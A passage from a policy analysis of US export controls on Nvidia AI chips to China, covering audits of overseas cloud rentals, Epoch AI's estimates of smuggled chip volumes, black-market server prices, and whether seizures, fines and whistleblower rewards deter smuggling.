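| Allocation logs | Which account used which chips, and when | Provider |
| Power and network data | Whether supposedly idle chips are running, and where data goes | Data center owner, utility and network carriers |

Bills are probably the easiest thing to check first. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting 758 of them costs about $13 million a year. A provider that bills Chinese customers much more than that at one site is probably over the limit, unless it charges unusually high prices or the customers use the recommender exception.

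An auditor could then try to account for every chip. Suppose a data center has 2,000 H100s, its contracts cover 1,100 and the operator says the other 900 are idle. Those 900 have a combined TPP of about 14 million, which exceeds the threshold. Under heavy load they would draw about 1.1 megawatts, so the site's electricity meter would show whether they were idle. The auditor would need customer names and allocations, but not the customers' data.

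This works poorly when the data center's customer is a middleman. A Singaporean reseller could lease 1,000 chips and rent them to a company in Shenzhen. The rule covers indirect access, but the data center's records would show only the reseller. BIS requires data centers to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership of their customers, which wouldn't help if the reseller is Singaporean-owned. A contract could require the reseller to disclose its own customers and let an auditor check its accounts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another Washington think tank, has called for stronger checks on the identity and ownership of companies that rent chips, ServerNews reports.

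Network data can help, but a Chinese customer can connect through another country or, like the four engineers, bring the data in a suitcase. The recommender exception is even harder to audit because the auditor has to know something about what the customer is running. Training a large language model typically keeps many chips working together for weeks, but companies also train recommender systems on large clusters, so this pattern of use can justify questions but doesn't prove a breach.

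Nvidia itself requires overseas cloud partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If the quota applies to capacity, a provider with 10,000 H100s at a site could meet it and still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies. That is more than six times the BIS threshold, so the provider could still need a license.

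### Whether to allow it

The case for permitting rental is that the chips stay outside China, under the provider's control. If relations worsened, or a customer turned out to be a military laboratory, the provider could close the account that day, which nobody could do with a server smuggled into China. Rental also earns revenue for American chip designers and foreign cloud companies, and Chinese companies with lawful access have less reason to pay smugglers or buy from Huawei.

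But a provider can't take back work that the chips have already done. A trained model fits on a few hard drives, and it stays in China after the account closes. Revoking access during training helps only if someone discovers the problem before the run ends, which may take a few months. It is more useful when a company rents chips to serve its users, because closing the account interrupts the service at once. Rental also frees chips inside China for other work, including military work that its owners wouldn't want to run on foreign machines.

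BIS says it is concerned that rented computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage. Most commercial rental presumably has no such purpose, but the same model can often serve both commercial and military or intelligence purposes. A provider that doesn't know who its customer is can't judge the risk or know when to close the account.

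The ability to revoke access is therefore a good argument for rental to identified customers under audit, but a weak one for the anonymous rental that existed before November. Under the case-by-case policy, BIS could approve a lease on condition that the provider names the final users, reports how much capacity each one receives and keeps the right to cut them off. If BIS instead refuses nearly every application, honest providers will lose their Chinese customers, some of whom will look for resellers who don't ask where they are based.

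## How much gets through, and what would deter it

Rented chips appear in a provider's accounts, but there is no complete record of smuggled chips, so analysts estimate the total from the schemes that have come to light and from what sellers in China say they can supply. Epoch AI made the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

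### Counting chips on the way out

Smuggled chips leave a lawful supply chain outside China and are then sold or passed on to users inside the country. Epoch AI estimated the flow out of lawful supply chains and the flow to users in China separately, since in principle the two should match.

For the first flow, the researchers listed twelve alleged schemes from indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts they knew had failed. Together the schemes involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were newer and much faster than the H100. Super Micro accounts for half of the computing power and Megaspeed for another 39%. The smallest scheme involved a college student with six chips.

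Both large entries could be too high, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs. It also assumes that the reports as a whole are about 80% accurate.

The researchers then divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light, which they put at about 25%. This is the weakest number in the model, because nobody has measured it for chips. They based it partly on the detection rates they cite for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They expect a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

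A rough calculation shows how much depends on this number. Three-quarters of the Super Micro entry, half of the Megaspeed entry and all of the smaller schemes add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and 80% of that is about 153,000.

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

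Epoch AI's own version, a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 for diversion and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That range is close to the spread in the table, so the detection rate probably accounts for most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives the top of its range for the detection rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another, which mainly affects the low end of the diversion estimate.

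Because the estimate divides by a fixed rate, it would rise by 200,000 H100-equivalents if prosecutors uncovered another scheme with 50,000. But the discovery might mean only that investigators are now finding a larger share of the smuggling.

### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The inputs come largely from journalists, who can survey this market because selling restricted chips is legal inside China. A team traveled through Asia for GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) and interviewed middlemen, users and repair shop owners.

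In July 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them, and many offered dozens of chips each month. *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores offering restricted chips that August and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted.

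The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that over $1 billion of chips had entered China in about three months, while the United States was restricting the H20. One seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that.

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings of separate cards about 400. That implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though they warn that the data are patchy and probably unreliable.

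For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each moved 204 to 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Values near the middle, about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000. These totals cover only sellers whom a reporter could find, and some buyers arrange their own smuggling instead. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the sellers it counts, which would raise the middle estimate to roughly 145,000.

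Counting sellers can also exaggerate the trade. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), follows a broker who went to Shenzhen in August 2026 to buy servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. He heard that the owner of some was staying at a hotel, went there, and found 40 or 50 people waiting. Every one he asked was another middleman. After two months he had completed no deals, and one would-be buyer had sent him forged bank records. If dozens of middlemen advertise the same few servers, a survey of advertisements will count those servers many times.

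The seller model gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion model because more documented cases support it. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the seller model's because both models occasionally produce very high totals. With equal weights, for example, draws of 300,000 from one model and 2 million from the other would average 1.15 million.

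Averaging the two models also narrows the range. The combined low end of 290,000 is higher than either model's low end, which would make sense if the models were independent measurements of the same thing. But they aren't fully independent, because five of the twelve diversion schemes also appear in the evidence about sellers. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than Epoch AI's range.

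### How independent the estimates are

Two other public estimates look similar. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. Grunewald and Fist gave a figure of about 140,000 chips, which Epoch AI converted to H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | None | None |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
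| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates share so many inputs that their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI also took its ranges for the number of sellers and their sales largely from Grunewald and Fist. All three rely on much of the same reporting, so if the 2024 surveys counted too many sellers, all three estimates are probably too high.

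Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is the main new evidence, but ChinaTalk also used the largest case on it, and ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 before the Super Micro charges to 312,000 afterward. Customs records are more independent. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese figures suggests a trade of broadly similar size, though lawful shipments may explain some of the gap.

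Much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers moved. Epoch AI's count of chips for 2025 is about 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its total in H100-equivalents is 54% higher because it assumes that about half were B200s or B300s. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as one H100-equivalent, although about a third were probably older A100s, which are much slower. Correcting this would lower its total to about 415,000 H100-equivalents.

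### Compared with China's other chips

ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies, almost half of them in the form of H20s. It puts the output of Chinese chip designers at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Combined with Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips, these figures imply that smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power inside China. The share would be 18% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 54% at the high end.

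The figure for Chinese designers may include an even larger leak. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips make up about 700,000 of the 904,000. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so Huawei would have needed about 1.9 million dies in total, and TSMC unknowingly made between two and three million for it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire considers it possible that nearly all of these Ascend chips contain TSMC dies. If so, about two-thirds of the computing power in China at the end of 2025 came from smuggling or from the TSMC failure.

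Supplies have grown since then. Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* that Nvidia had almost no share of the Chinese market for months before its licensed sales began. The $2.4 billion of licensed products it sold in the quarter to October would be about 85,000 H200s at $28,000 each, and an H200 has the same computing speed as an H100.

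Chinese production has probably added more. McGuire's middle forecast was that Huawei would make a million AI chips in 2026, equivalent on paper to at most about 770,000 H100s. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance in practice. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025, so it can't show whether smuggling has kept up.

### What a smuggled server sells for

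Prices in China are more current than any estimate of quantity. The best-documented are for the B300 server, whose US factory price is about $550,000, according to 财经杂志. The April, September and October prices below also come from the magazine, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. TechNews, a Taiwanese site, relayed the December 2025 and June 2026 prices from *Financial Times* interviews with Chinese traders. The latest price comes from the *South China Morning Post*, as reported in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

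| Date | Quoted price in China | Mark-up over $550,000 | Chance of seizure at which smuggling stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $600,000 | 9% | 8% |
| April 2026 | $820,000–$1.04 million | 49–90% | 33–47% |
| June 2026 | Over $1.2 million | Over 117% | Over 54% |
| September 2026 | Over $2.2 million | Over 307% | Over 75% |
| October 10, 2026 | Over $2.5 million | Over 361% | Over 78% |
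| December 2026 | $3 million | 445% | 82% |

These are asking prices, and many deals collapse. The factory price may also have been different in 2025. Mark-ups on earlier deals varied a lot. According to Epoch AI, one broker sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million, while another sold $180 million of chips for $230 million, a mark-up of 28%.

Prices for older hardware also rose. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze.

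The rental market suggests a shortage of AI chips specific to China, although strong demand everywhere could also have pushed up Chinese prices. The price of renting B300s in China rose almost 10% in the weeks after mid-November, when the United States restricted rentals abroad. In the United States, it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, according to 方. Resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300 servers and were offering buyers H200s, H100s and A100s instead.

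### When seizure makes smuggling unprofitable

The last column of the table comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a smuggler buys a server for price P and can sell it in China at a mark-up m, for P(1 + m). If officials seize it, which happens with probability p, the smuggler loses the server but pays no other penalty. The average profit is

(1 − p)(1 + m)P − P

and it falls to zero when p = m/(1 + m). At a 50% mark-up, smuggling stops paying once officials seize more than a third of the goods. At 100%, they have to seize half. Shipping, bribes and brokers' fees would lower these thresholds somewhat.

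The formula also gives a rough upper limit on the share of servers that officials were seizing. Smugglers were still operating at the end of 2025, when the mark-up on a B300 server was apparently about 9%. If the prices are right, smugglers can't have expected to lose more than about 8% of their servers, so nearly all of them must have been getting through.

A recent case from Taiwan provides a rare count of both intercepted and smuggled servers. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, reports that authorities intercepted 56 of the 64 because of problems with their documents. In total, 74 servers reached China, apparently including some that took other routes. The authorities therefore caught 43% of the 130 servers, a very good result for a paperwork check. That rate would have made smuggling unprofitable at April's lower price. At a sale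 price of $3 million per server, however, the smugglers would still make an average profit of about $1.2 million on each server they bought, including those they lost.

Better enforcement can make smuggling more tempting for those who remain in the business. Seizures reduce supply, which raises the price, so smugglers can lose more shipments and still make a profit. Fewer chips arrive, which is the purpose of the controls, but the trade doesn't necessarily end.

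More lawful supply would lower the mark-up on smuggled chips, which would make any given rate of seizure a stronger deterrent. According to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025. But increasing lawful supply means giving Chinese companies chips that the controls would otherwise deny them.

### Fines, prison and losing a supplier

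A fine can deter a smuggler even if the goods get through. If officials seized nothing but fined some smugglers the usual maximum, twice the value of the transaction, smuggling would lose money on average once the chance of a fine exceeded 25% at a 100% mark-up, or 41% at December's price. These thresholds are half the figures in the table's last column.

Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25%, which looks almost high enough by comparison, includes schemes that journalists discovered and that never led to a fine. Its researchers included these because they were estimating the number of smuggled chips, but smugglers worry about detection only if it leads to punishment.

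Even a fine that is certain to be imposed deters little if the government can't collect it. A front company that buys ten B300 servers and sells them for $30 million makes a profit of $24.5 million. BIS could fine it $60 million two years later, but by then its owners will probably have moved the profit elsewhere. Losing the servers in transit is therefore a much bigger threat to such a company than any later penalty.

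Being caught later is a serious threat to a company with factories, bank accounts and customers in the United States, because it can't easily abandon them. An investigation can also harm its share price and its access to American technology long before it is fined. Grunewald and Fist calculate that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, which was more than the bureau's annual budget at the time.

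American law allows up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation of the export rules. Prison sentences apply to people rather than companies, so nobody can avoid one by dissolving a front company. But the threat is strong only for people who live in the United States or a country that will extradite them, or who want to travel to one of those countries. A broker in Shenzhen breaks no Chinese law by reselling the chips and may never have to leave China.

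Losing a supplier can hurt companies that American courts can't reach. If each of a smuggler's orders has a 25% chance of exposing the scheme, and exposure ends all further supply, the smuggler can expect to place about four orders. This limits how much one buyer can divert, if sellers tell one another whom they have cut off and recognize the same people when they set up a new company. The threat of being cut off works best on real cloud companies, which can't stay in business for long without new chips. Nvidia's 51% quota for non-Chinese customers depends on the same threat.

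Cutting off one smuggling route may just move the trade to another. Smugglers have begun buying in Europe and shipping through Hong Kong, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe*. Closing the old route still helps if the new one is slower or more expensive, but it hasn't deterred the smugglers.

Paying informants might raise the risk for violators more cheaply than hiring inspectors. Grunewald and Fist recommend a program modeled on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. Senators introduced a bill in April 2025 to create a similar program for export controls. Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators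 and keep part of the money.

Smuggling seems well suited to this approach because many people have to know about it. The brokers in Shenzhen already worry that someone will report them, and 财经杂志 reports that server owners use layers of middlemen partly for protection. But a reward that comes out of the penalty is worth nothing when the smuggler is a front company with no assets. The government would then have to pay informants from its own budget, perhaps based on the value of the goods it seized.

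### Do the controls work?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that hardware controls would be futile even without smuggling. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent reported in its published notes that it trained the model on H20s, which were legal to sell to China at the time. It made up for the weaker chips with better software, which uses only part of the model's network for each piece of text, calculates with shorter numbers and divides the model's data across the memory of many chips. Gupta and colleagues call the controls "leaky proxies" for China's military use of AI, which is what Washington wants to limit.

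They also show that a company's published code can reveal something about its hardware. Tencent's training scripts used a communication library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia first supported in 2020, and a type of direct connection that Nvidia limits to data center products. These details ruled out most other chips but didn't distinguish between recent Nvidia generations or show how Tencent got the hardware. Companies can easily stop publishing such code.

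The example is weaker evidence than it seems that export controls are futile. Gupta and colleagues judged Hunyuan-Large mainly against other openly available models, and they credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance. By computing speed, the measure ChinaTalk uses, the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's performance, so a company needs almost seven H20s to match one H100. The H20 does have more memory, which makes it better at running finished models. American companies can also use the same software techniques on far more chips. The H20 was legal because of where the government set its threshold, and better monitoring could not have changed that.

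McGuire argues that the controls still constrain China even though some chips get through. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, he expects the company to produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By late 2027, Nvidia's best chip should be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to computing power is its biggest constraint. Grunewald and Fist add that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, which suggests that American chips were hard to replace.

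McGuire's comparison covers one Chinese company and leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so it overstates the shortage that Chinese AI developers face. It is better evidence that the controls on chipmaking machines work, since he credits them with holding back China's best factories. Chinese buyers' willingness to pay $3 million for a smuggled server also suggests that China cannot make enough good chips of its own.

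After reports that B300s had turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible on a global scale, since Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But the controls are meant to limit China, where the same chips would make up about a third of the total. They would also roughly equal the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025.

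Smuggled chips are somewhat less useful than the same number bought lawfully, because Nvidia won't service them. ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster running, but GamersNexus found independent shops repairing banned chips with parts salvaged from dead ones.

The price data suggest that the controls' effect has grown. A mark-up of 9% would hardly have slowed a rich AI company at the end of 2025. By December 2026, $1 billion bought about 330 B300 servers at the Shenzhen price, compared with about 1,800 at the American factory price. If companies really pay that much, the controls now impose a heavy cost on those that buy through smugglers, but a much smaller one on those that already own large clusters or can rent abroad.

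High prices also make Chinese chips more attractive. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets toward domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by 方. That gives Huawei and its rivals more money and more customers to help improve their software. Whether they can turn the money into enough good chips depends largely on chipmaking machines, which are much easier to track than servers.
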